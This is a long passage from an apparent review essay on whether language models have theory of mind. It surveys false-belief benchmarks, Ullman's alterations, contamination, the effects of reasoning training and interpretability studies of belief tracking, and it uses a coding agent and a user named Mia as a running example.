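Both people and models leaned towards the original place when the last sentence used "thinks" instead of "looks for". They did so whether or not the character had seen the move, so the word made true beliefs look false. A likely reason is that we tend to say "John knows" when John is right, so "John thinks" carries a hint that he isn't. Rakoczy explains children's trouble with true-belief questions in much the same way. (Wellman and colleagues, though, found no significant difference between the two wordings in children.)

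The effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, so word habits learned from text could account for all of it. But the effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the models.

A model that had learned only that the word "thinks" tends to accompany mistakes would do well on false-belief stories, and its score would look like evidence of belief attribution. Researchers could detect this with true-belief controls that use the same wording, because the model would get those wrong.

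### When text is the only evidence

A researcher who asks a coding agent "Where does Mia think the timeout is?" hints that Mia may be wrong. The researcher also supplies the complement structure of the answer, "Mia thinks the timeout is in ...", so the agent only has to fill in the file name. When Mia herself writes "Raise the timeout to 60 seconds in config.py", she takes the location for granted. Her request contains no such hint or structure, so the agent would have to come up with "Mia thinks the timeout is in config.py" by itself.

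The user might have written "I think it's in config.py". De Villiers and de Villiers note that in English "I think" often means little more than "maybe", and an agent that reads it that way has a reason to check. If agents respond to wording as the smaller models did, they will get the clearest warnings from users who already suspect they are wrong, and no such warning from users who are sure of a mistake.

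Real sessions also lack the balance of the 192 passages, which mention each place equally often. Mia's message makes config.py the last file mentioned, while settings.toml may appear twenty times in search results or not at all. An agent's prediction may therefore reflect only how recently or how often each name appeared.

Researchers can test a child without words, but not a coding agent, since even the code and the git history reach it as text. They can, however, replace the story that Omar moved the timeout while Mia was away with a record of dated changes and the names of who made them. If the agent predicts Mia's mistake from the story but not from the record, its success depended on a description of who was there and who wasn't.

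If an agent failed a test in which the evidence was in the record, we would need to interpret that failure as cautiously as the infants' failures, because an agent that never opens the git history has no evidence that Mia missed the change.

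## Whether language models' passes survive changed tests

In early 2023, Kosinski circulated a first version of his study, which reported that the best model of the time did as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tests. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, changed a few words in some of the study's stories and got wrong answers. Researchers have argued ever since about what those wrong answers mean.

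### A bag that anyone can see into

One of the stories is an unexpected-contents test. A bag holds popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, reads the label. When completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag out of transparent plastic and added that its contents are visible. Sam still reads the wrong label, but she should now believe the bag contains popcorn because she can see it. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability.

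GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read (98%), when a friend had told her to ignore the label and she believed the friend (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In a change-of-location story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark, too, would think the cat was in the basket.

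The access rule would explain the error about Mark, who comes back to a closed box and can't see the cat. But a model that followed the rule would get the transparent bag right, so GPT-3.5 wasn't following it consistently. Its answers were also sensitive to formatting that had nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn in a sentence about which snack Sam loves eating, but it favoured chocolate when the prompt accidentally included an extra space.

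Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average score. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we suspect that it has memorised the small problems rather than learned 99% of multiplication.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues wrote more stories with the same alterations. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the questions right on the original change-of-location stories, and 83.3% when someone had told the absent person about the move. It got none right when the containers were transparent, or when the object sat on top of them instead of inside. An older model, text-davinci-002, got 66.7% and 71.4% right on those two alterations. Newer models did better than older ones on the original stories but worse on these two alterations.

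A model could answer "chocolate" for at least three reasons. It may have recognised a familiar story and given its usual ending. It may represent what Sam believes but get an ordinary step of reasoning wrong, such as working out that she can see through clear plastic. Or it may have no representation of Sam's belief at all, in which case its right answer to the original story wasn't evidence of one. A single wrong answer doesn't show which explanation is right, but they predict different mistakes on other tests.

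### Familiar stories

Contamination means that a test, or something very like it, was in a model's training data. The Sally-Anne test appears widely online, so a model may have been trained on the answer many times. Shapira and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI can check this for the GPT models, because the company doesn't publish their training data. They also found that models did best on the oldest datasets, though researchers deliberately make newer ones harder.

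Researchers can write new stories to avoid testing models on ones they may have seen in training. Keller and Eisenmann describe a dataset that one team built from scratch, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people in every task. Once new stories are published, however, later models may be trained on them. Ullman apologised to future researchers in a footnote for probably spoiling his own alterations in this way.

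Rewording a test may not be enough either, because a model can learn the plot without having seen the particular story. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, trained a small Llama model on 79,700 questions and answers about computer-generated stories. Its score on ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne stories, rose from 68% to 95%, but its score on FANToM, which uses long conversations, stayed below 1%. The model did learn something general, since it also coped with stories that had more people and events than those in its training. Still, a high score on one format can come from training on that format, and outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on.

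### What changes with size and further training

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models on the 192 balanced passages that Trott's team had used. The models included OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They searched that data and found none of the passages, which rules out the simplest kind of contamination for OLMo 2.

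Among the 17 models, larger ones did better on false-belief passages and worse on true-belief ones. OLMo 2's scores at the end of its initial training on text show how much this pattern depends on the wording of each passage's last sentence. Each percentage comes from 48 passages.

| Size of OLMo 2 (billions of weights) | "Thinks", false belief | "Thinks", true belief | "Goes to get", false belief | "Goes to get", true belief |
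|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| 7 | 56% | 69% | 4% | 100% |
| 13 | 94% | 19% | 54% | 90% |
| 32 | 98% | 35% | 83% | 75% |

The passages come in matched pairs, so a model that ignored what the character had seen would give the same answer to both passages in a pair, and its false-belief and true-belief scores would add up to 100%. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model's scores add up to only 113%, because it chose the original place nearly every time, whether or not the character had watched the move. A researcher who used only false-belief passages with "thinks" would have seen scores rise from 29% to 98% and might have concluded that belief attribution emerges as models get larger.

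The table also shows that larger versions of OLMo 2 make more use of what the character saw. With "goes to get", the largest model's two scores add up to 158%, compared with 102% for the smallest. But the larger versions have also learned a strong bias tied to the word "thinks", which can hide this improvement. Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise say that the pattern doesn't rule out genuine theory of mind.

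After the initial training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, and sometimes to write out its reasoning before it answers. Both kinds of training raised overall accuracy in the 17 models. Instruction training also reduced the models' difficulty with false beliefs when the word "thinks" was missing. Reasoning training increased that difficulty and lowered true-belief scores, so those models depended even more on the wording.

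### Whether reasoning helps

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, are more optimistic. They wrote new stories on Ullman's principles and gave them to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model, which they ran with its reasoning switched on and off. All of them were perfect on the ordinary Sally-Anne test. On the alterations other than transparent containers and objects placed on top in the change-of-location stories, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% without.

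De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes a model more reliable at reaching answers it could already reach, without giving it a new ability. One of Claude's mistakes supports this. Without reasoning, Claude answered that a man would believe the label "nike shoes" on a shoe box, even though he had put toys in the box and labelled it himself. Claude corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

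On the two remaining alterations, every score was zero except GPT-5's half marks when the containers were transparent. In one story, a flower stands on a chest, and somebody moves it onto a suitcase while its owner is at school. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that the owner would go to the chest, although the flower was in plain sight.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. This is plausible, but the same models did well on unexpected-contents stories with a transparent container, which seem to require just as much picturing. Claude's remark about a classic task fits better with a memorised plot in which anyone who has been away looks for an object where they left it.

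De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from another team that show a similar tendency. On a reworded version of ToMi, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions right at its lowest reasoning effort. At its highest, it got 99.5% of false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of true-belief questions. The average was 64% both times, so the extra reasoning changed the mix of errors without improving overall accuracy. OpenAI's larger o1 did improve with effort, from 67.8% to 73%.

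Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three benchmarks and found that reasoning gave no consistent advantage. On HiToM, which has nested beliefs and deceptive characters, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Some of this may be an artefact of the output limit, which was 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English) for most outputs. DeepSeek R1's errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of them could be answers that were cut off. The limit is a less likely explanation for why reasoning models improved when the answer options were removed. That improvement suggests that the models had been picking the most likely option from the list.

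GPT-5 is the newest model with results reported here on Ullman's alterations, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The leading models of late 2026 probably pass the transparent-container stories, because they reason better and Ullman's stories have been public for almost four years.

### Slips that have nothing to do with belief

If a model fails because it misses a general reasoning step, supplying that step should correct its answer. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-4 with 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time. Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the woman in the story looked at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. The score was only 27% when the added text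 said instead that she recognised what was on the label, so the improvement did not come from the longer text.

GPT-4 could therefore use the fact that she knew what was in the container, but it often failed to infer this from her looking. It is debatable whether that is a general slip rather than a failure of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues say that inferring what people recognise from what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind, and the sentence that worked best almost gives the answer away.

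Sclar and colleagues found clearer errors. Their program builds a story a few events at a time, questions a model about it, and favours the versions that the model gets wrong. Characters enter and leave rooms, move things, talk, watch in secret or get distracted by a phone. The program tracks what each character knows, so the correct answers don't depend on a language model, and a human checker agreed with 99 out of 100 of them.

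On the hardest kinds of story, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. Both models are now old, and the stories were selected to be difficult for each one. GPT-4o got 61% right on a broader sample of questions, still about stories built to be difficult for it. The more useful result is that GPT-4o had often lost track of what happened in the story. It got 37% right on questions that need no theory of mind because every character would give the same answer, compared with 58% on questions where the characters' answers would differ.

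Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, asked how much easier the tests would be if a program tracked the situation in the story. A language model first translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions. An ordinary program then carries out the actions one by one, skips any that are impossible, and records the situation after each. The model answers the question from that record.

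On MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people looking for things at home, GPT-4o scored 61% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 88% with a method that translates the story and then runs a program. Humans scored 82.5%. On MuMa-ToM, which involves several people, the method raised GPT-4o's score from 42% to 89%, compared with 93.5% for humans. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less on both benchmarks but reached about the same scores. Much of GPT-4o's gain came from the translation, which raised its scores to 77% and 80% without running the program.

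Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test reading and state tracking, which means keeping track of how a situation changes. That conclusion is a little too strong, because their program also records which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. Many false-belief questions require little more than this record, and anyone who accepts the access rule would say they require nothing more.

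GPT-4o still made some errors when it had a correct record of events. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of these errors and attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and the model concluded that she had been looking for chips. The model was wrong about what Karen wanted, and no list of events would have prevented that mistake.

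A model may also pass largely by using general operations that aren't specific to beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components in one model that respond to outdated photographs as well as to false beliefs.

### One theory or many habits

A model with no representation of belief might still do well on most of these tests. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for more than right answers. A model with a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions should be able to apply it in different settings, and to use it both to predict actions from beliefs and desires and to infer beliefs and desires from actions.

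The tests are set in two invented worlds. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the prompt gives his tastes and his beliefs about what is inside. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes. In the other world, he is at a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. Genres replace fruits and waiting replaces walking, so each situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other.

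In the fruit world, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a model that combined beliefs, desires and costs than with models that left one of them out. This agreement is easier to achieve than it sounds, because "box" is the right answer 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions in the fruit world also had a correlation of only 0.48 with its predictions in the film world.

Muchovej and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the action and asked for the mental state behind it. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well between the two worlds (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly correlated (0.18). They also checked whether these inferences were consistent with its predictions of actions. If GPT-4o explains Jason's walk to the basket by a certain belief, it should predict the same walk when told that he has that belief. Its answers fell well short of this consistency in both worlds.

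This result is better evidence against a single theory of mind than any of Ullman's stories, because it doesn't depend on one odd detail and GPT-4o didn't have to reason as people do to pass. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o represents no beliefs, because the model inferred beliefs more consistently than anything else. The researchers also expected near-perfect consistency, which people might not achieve either. They tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

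An agent that works for Mia has to infer what she believes and wants from her request, and then predict from that what she will do if it changes settings.toml without telling her. An agent that handles the two tasks separately could attribute her request to a mistaken belief and still fail to predict that she will open the wrong file.

### People fail some of these stories too

Pi and colleagues note that people in Strachan's study also did relatively poorly when the container was transparent. The adults who read Trott's 192 passages found true beliefs slightly harder than false ones, but nobody concludes from this that these adults lack a concept of belief. Many children who pass the false-belief test fail true-belief controls.

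One reason models fail altered stories may be that readers expect a story to mention things that matter. They may assume the label on a transparent bag is relevant because the story mentions it. Rakoczy explains children's failures in a similar way, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail as important. A failure on an altered story is hard to interpret unless people have also been tested on it.

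The reply has limits, because probably few adults would forget that Mark moved the cat himself, and a small human weakness wouldn't excuse a model's score of zero.

### What a robust pass would show

If a model passes tests based on many unpublished stories, including ones in which a small change reverses the answer, it must be using the details of who saw and heard what rather than repeating a memorised ending. This supports Bennett's argument from simplicity.

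Passing Ullman's altered tests still doesn't settle whether a model attributes beliefs. The rule "people look for a thing where they last saw it or heard that it was" gives the right answer about the transparent bag, the friend's warning, the cat on top of the box, and the question about Mark. This rule slightly extends Povinelli's and doesn't refer to beliefs. Ullman's alterations are good at detecting a model that has learned only the plot, but he didn't design them to detect one that follows this rule.

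Ullman expected later models to pass his tests, and argued that we could still doubt that they understand beliefs while trusting the same tests for children. He says we judge minds partly by the process that produces the behaviour, and a child learns from orders of magnitude less language than a model does. His position is reasonable as long as some evidence could change a sceptic's mind. If no pattern of answers could, that evidence would have to come from inside the model.

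The transparent-bag test is easy to adapt for a coding agent. Suppose the program prints "timeout loaded from settings.toml" whenever it starts, and Mia quotes that line when she asks the agent to change config.py. Omar still moved the setting while she was away, so an agent that relies only on the standard false-belief story will tell her that she missed the move. An agent that considers what she has seen should look for another reason why she named the old file.

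## What a language model computes when it passes

A model could pass a false-belief test by having memorised the plot, by following a rule about who saw what, or by representing what someone believes. When a model's weights are public, researchers can try to distinguish these explanations by examining its internal activity while it answers. The most relevant experiment so far found that a language model processes a person's mistaken belief much as it processes an out-of-date copy of a list in a program.

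### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. It revises these numbers in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the activations at the last token of a question can contain the information the model needs to answer it.

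Researchers use a probe to look for beliefs in a model's activations. They run the model on many stories in which each character's belief is known, record the activations, and train the probe to sort the stories by that belief. If the probe also succeeds on new stories, the activations contain information about the belief. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 with two small models and found that the models represented a character's belief separately from what the reader knows. In later work by Bortoletto and colleagues, the representations of characters' beliefs shifted when the prompt changed in ways that should not have mattered, while the representations of what was true stayed fairly stable.

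A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. To find out what the model uses, researchers need an activation intervention, in which they change the activations during a run and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they copy some of the activations from a run on one text into a run on another. In steering, they shift the activations in a chosen direction, such as the average difference between the activations for false-belief and true-belief stories.

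Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction can disturb an answer. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, told a small model that a cup was one colour in reality and another in a painting. A probe could read the painted colour from the activations 94% of the time, but steering along the average difference between the two colours' contexts changed the model's answer only 48% of the time, within the range for random directions (16% to 58%). They could control the answer reliably only when they used a search procedure to find the right directions.

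### A picture in place of a mistaken person

If a model's activity changes when Sally's belief becomes false, the change might have nothing to do with Sally having a mind. A good control would keep the story's structure but replace Sally with something that has no beliefs.

Zaitchik-Samet (1989) described such a control for children in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, and published it in 1990 under the name Deborah Zaitchik. In one puppet skit, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on the bed and takes a photograph of her. Ernie then moves her to the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to the child and asks where Rubber Duckie is in the picture. The right answer is the bed, because Bert took the photograph before Ernie moved her. Psychologists call this the false-photograph task.

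Zaitchik reasoned that if young children fail false-belief tests because they don't understand minds, they should find questions about photographs easier. They didn't, and in one of her experiments four-year-olds were right 94% of the time about beliefs but 72% of the time about photographs. She concluded that young children have a broader problem with representations.

In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues found that 66 children had similar average scores on the photograph and false-belief tasks, but success on one barely predicted success on the other (a correlation of 0.15). In another experiment, making children look at the back of the photograph raised their score from 35% to 67%, while making them look at the mistaken person hardly helped with the belief question. So the two tasks may be about equally hard for different reasons, and a child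 who passes the photograph task may still not understand false beliefs.

### Belief stories, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues adapted this comparison for language models and added a third kind of task, written in Python. Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and they repeated some analyses on Gemma-2-27B. Both are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

In one of the belief stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, the truck's owner moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to predict where Alice would go to find it, and the right answer is Elm Avenue. In the true-belief version, she watches the move, so the right answer is Juniper Lane.

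In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say which street the truck is on in the picture. The answer is again Elm Avenue, or Juniper Lane if the photographer takes the picture after the move.

The code version looks like this:

```
a = ['D', 'R', '8', 'G', 'X', 'D']
b = a.copy()
a[1] = 'S'
```

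The model has to give the value of b[1], the second item in list b (Python counts from zero). The second line copies the list, so the later change to a doesn't affect b, and the answer is R. If the second line were "b = a", b would be an alias, another name for the same list, and the answer would be S.

Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list all keep an old value after the world has changed. Sahin and colleagues call this divergence. To find the attention heads that track it, they ran pairs of prompts and copied the output of one head at a time, at the last token, from one run into the other.

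They also had to separate the answer from whether Alice's belief differs from the truck's actual location. Suppose that in story 1 the truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it, while in story 2 it moves from Juniper to Elm and she watches. The right answer to both is Elm, so copying a head's output from story 2 into story 1 should make no difference if the head carries only the answer. But if it carries the information that Alice is up to date, the copy should push the model towards Juniper, where the truck now is in story 1.

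Each head's score measures this push. Let L(y) be the model's raw score, or logit, for answer y before the copying, and L\*(y) its logit afterwards. If y is the correct answer and y′ is the answer that the copied information should favour, then

score = [L\*(y′) − L\*(y)] − [L(y′) − L(y)]

A positive score means that the head pushed the model towards the predicted answer.

In Qwen's belief stories, the heads that tracked divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When two prompts differed in both divergence and answer, the sum of a head's separate effects closely predicted its combined effect (a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads). The model seems to compute whether the belief is out of date and then retrieve the corresponding location.

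Mostly the same heads tracked divergence in all three tasks. With negative scores set to zero, the heads' scores correlated at 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. (With negative scores included, the correlation between belief and code was 0.87.) Surprisingly, the belief stories were closer to the Python code than to the photograph stories. But most heads do little in any of the tasks, and only 49 had a significant effect on divergence in the belief stories, so these correlations mainly reflect a few dozen heads.

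The same heads could carry different information in each task. To test this, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 divergence heads, chosen using the belief stories, in directions calculated separately from each task. The table shows how far each direction shifted the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own direction.

| Task the model was doing | Direction from belief stories | Direction from photograph stories | Direction from code |
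|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A direction calculated from Python lists changed the model's answer about Alice three-quarters as effectively as one calculated from belief stories. This is the best evidence that the tasks share a mechanism, because shuffling the same directions among the 22 heads removed almost all of the effect. Directions from the belief and photograph stories transferred less well to code, where they had less than 40% of the code direction's effect, so part of what the heads carry about copied lists seems specific to code.

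To test whether the divergence signal directs the retrieval heads' attention, Sahin and colleagues steered the model just before most of those heads. The heads' attention shifted between the old and current locations as predicted, but the answer often stayed the same. Adding the false-belief direction to true-belief stories made the model name the old location 31% of the time, while subtracting it from false-belief stories made the model name the current location only 5% of the time. The signal appears to influence retrieval, but it doesn't determine the answer by itself.

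Order is also a confound in the stories, because the outdated location always comes before the current one. A head that seems to track divergence might only track order. The researchers did not control for this in the stories, but in code they could vary position separately. There, the heads' activity matched the difference between copy and alias much better than it matched any measure of position, and the heads still affected the answer when its position was the same in both prompts.

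### What happens before the last token

Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also performs some computation specific to beliefs. They intervened at the end of the prompt, by which point the model may already have computed that Alice missed the move. That earlier step requires different knowledge in each of the three tasks. The model has to infer that someone who drives away can't see the truck, that a photograph doesn't change after it is taken, or that ".copy()" makes a separate list. Any computation specific to beliefs could happen during this step, before the shared heads use the result.

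*Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in the Pythia models. Masking these heads made the models worse at questions about belief, which shows that the heads matter for such questions, but not that they matter only for such questions. Sahin's divergence heads would also have looked like belief heads if the researchers had tested only stories about people.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model uses information about who can see what. The researchers gave the model, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They then asked it what a character believes a container holds.

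They found that the model repeatedly uses an operation they call a lookback. It works a bit like a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and the other kept by the owner. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and attaches the marks for Carla and her container to the second drink. When asked about Carla and the container, the model matches their marks to the ones on that drink and retrieves the mark "second". It then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

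To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran a second story in which Carla came first and her drink was tea. They copied activity from the last token of that run into the original run. If the activity contained the word "tea", the model should output "tea". If it contained only the mark "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer". Copying from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", although neither story would normally lead to that answer. Copying from layers after 56 produced "tea". This is strong evidence that the model first determines which drink to look up and only later retrieves the word.

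When one character in the story can also observe the other, the model uses another lookback to give the observer access to what the other character did. Without that access, the right answer in these stories is "unknown". The main experiments therefore test whether the model can tell knowledge from ignorance, not whether it can work out what a mistaken person thinks. The operation that gives the observer access is close to the first part of the access rule, that people know about the things they see.

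### Belief and reality in one slot

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps a person's belief separate from the truth. They told models from three families that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, then asked about either her belief or the cup's actual color.

Some directions in the activations controlled the colour in the model's answer about Anna's belief. The same directions controlled its answer about reality, with 87% to 95% as much effect. The model therefore seems to store both colours in the same kind of place, which the paper calls a value slot.

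The slot also illustrates the limits of probes. In one of the models, a probe at the colour word could distinguish perfectly between a colour that came from the sentence about Anna's belief and one that came from the sentence about reality. But the intervention showed that the directions controlling the colour made almost no use of this difference, so the probe result alone does not establish that the model kept beliefs in a separate store.

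The difference mattered at the end of the question, where another set of directions, the router, selected which colour to read. Steele and colleagues copied the belief router from a text about a different object with a different colour. The model then answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the colour from the other text. When they removed the belief router from a normal run of OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

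In their other paper, Steele and colleagues found that routers for beliefs, paintings, past events and hypothetical situations have a lot in common. They measured how well directions from one context worked in another, on a scale from 0 (the same as random directions) to 1 (as well as in their original context). Average scores in three small models ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, and belief did not stand out.

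A sentence such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" states the belief, so the model only has to remember it. In other stories, the model had to infer a character's belief from which of two people she saw painting the cup. Changing whom she saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases, but adding similar information after a stated belief rarely changed it. Steele and colleagues conclude that stated and inferred beliefs reach the same slot by different routes. A computation specific to belief is more likely to occur in the route for inferred beliefs than in the slot.

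### Does a shared mechanism deflate the pass?

Taking a pass as evidence that a model attributes beliefs assumes that nothing simpler than representing a belief would produce the right answers. Sahin's results make this assumption harder to defend. A model could keep an old and a current version of a situation and answer from whichever version the question is about. It needs this ability for Python lists anyway, and it could use it to answer questions about Sally without treating her as having beliefs.

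Some evidence suggests that being able to track a copy isn't enough for children to pass false-belief tests. Perner and colleagues showed 17 children, most of them three or younger, a cardboard doll called Curly with a print on his T-shirt. His friend Blondy got the same print, and then Curly changed his. When asked what was on Blondy's shirt, 94% of the children were right, although children of that age usually fail false-belief tests. Only 53% were right about a drawing of Curly made before he changed his print.

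A copied Python list is more like Blondy's T-shirt than like Sally's belief. It once matched the original, but it doesn't represent the original's current state, so it can't be wrong about it. If children need an extra step to get from copies to beliefs, the similarity between belief and code in Qwen could mean that the model lacks this step, or that the step happens before the shared heads. The comparison is only suggestive, because the children came from a highly selective nursery and did not take a false-belief test in that experiment.

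On the more generous reading, attributing beliefs relies partly on general-purpose mechanisms, and we should expect a model to reuse them. Anyone who works out where Sally will look has to keep two locations apart and retrieve the right one. Children's false-belief scores are related to their language and self-control, but researchers don't conclude from this that children have no concept of belief. Similarly, finding general-purpose mechanisms in a model doesn't show that it has no others.

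But people do seem to have something else. Sahin and colleagues note that the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region, responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* lists 15 brain-imaging studies that used this comparison. According to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign pass photograph tasks but struggle with false beliefs, as autistic children do.

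The extra brain activity in the imaging studies might come from handling conflicting views of the present rather than from thinking about minds in particular. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives the example of Julia, who thinks an ice-cream van is at the lake when it has gone to the town hall instead. She and the reader disagree about where the van is now, whereas an old photograph involves no such conflict.

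The deflationary reading is the safer one for the simple stories that Sahin and colleagues used, because a general operation is enough to pass them. The results also count against pure memorisation, since we would not expect a model that had only memorised what happens to Sally's marble to use the same heads for a copied list. The model's computation is more flexible than recalling a plot, but it may not amount to attributing a belief.

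### Mia as an outdated copy

A coding agent has plenty of practice with values that have gone stale, such as copied variables and old versions of files. It could pass a false-belief test about Mia by treating her as a copy of the project from the last time she looked at it:

```
mia = project.copy()
project["timeout_file"] = "settings.toml"
```

When asked which file Mia will open, the agent reads the value in `mia`, which is still `config.py`. If she has read and approved Omar's change, the value in `mia` was copied after the move, and the agent answers `settings.toml`. It would pass both the false-belief test and the true-belief controls. It could also give Mia a useful warning, but it would be using the same operation it uses to track a stale variable.

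This would fail when Mia believes something that was never true. For example, she may have misread the documentation and think the timeout is in minutes, when it has always been in seconds. No earlier version of the project contains this mistake, so an agent that can choose only between old and current values couldn't identify her belief. It would need to represent what she believes separately from the project's history. Sahin and colleagues haven't tested a character who receives false information after seeing the truth, but they suggest it for future work. For the simpler cases, a useful control would be to replace Mia with an outdated document.

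They also suggest using stories in which several people hold different beliefs and there are at least three possible answers. With only two locations, a signal for "use the old value" is hard to tell from one for "avoid the current value". Psychologists added a third hiding place to the false-belief test for much the same reason. A coding agent that works for both Mia and Omar would also have to track whose information is out of date, which a single signal for divergence wouldn't show.

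All of these experiments are about characters in a text, and a model may represent its user differently. They also mostly examine what a model reports. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule for sorting objects, under which blue and green objects went to Anna and red and brown objects went to Ben. They found directions in the model's activations that changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. Other directions changed the recipient every time but the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. A coding agent's answer about where Mia will look and its choice of which file to edit could likewise depend on different activations, even if both start from the same information about her.

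## Whether coding agents act on a user's mistaken belief

Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models check only whether a model can predict what someone will do. They call this ability literal theory of mind and contrast it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the other person. If a researcher asks an agent where Mia will look and it answers "config.py", it has reported her belief. It has acted on her belief only if it would have made a different edit, or told her something different about the edit, had she believed something else.

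### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues had language models play rock, paper, scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured how far each model fell short of the best possible play, which they call regret:

average regret = (1/T) × Σₜ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's score in round t, and r\*ₜ is the score of a player who always makes the winning reply. A player who picks moves at random has an average regret of 1.

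Llama 2 70B had an average regret of 0.97, hardly better than chance. Yet when the researchers asked it in a separate prompt what the opponent would do next, it was right 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. The best language model in this experiment, Mixtral, had a regret of 0.54. These models are from 2023, and a leading model today probably wouldn't lose to an opponent that only plays rock. But the experiment shows that a model can make a correct prediction and still not use it when choosing what to do.

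Riemer and colleagues also point out that acting well doesn't require an explicit model of the other player. In rock-paper-scissors, a player could learn that paper keeps winning without ever thinking about the opponent.

### Agents that share a house

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how newer models report a teammate's beliefs with how they act on them, using the same tasks for both. Agents run by a language model, usually three, share a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows things that the others don't, and can send only a few messages. To complete a task, the agents have to get the house into a particular state, such as a certain object being on a certain table. At the end, the researchers also ask each agent about a teammate's beliefs, such as what state the teammate thinks the fridge is in.

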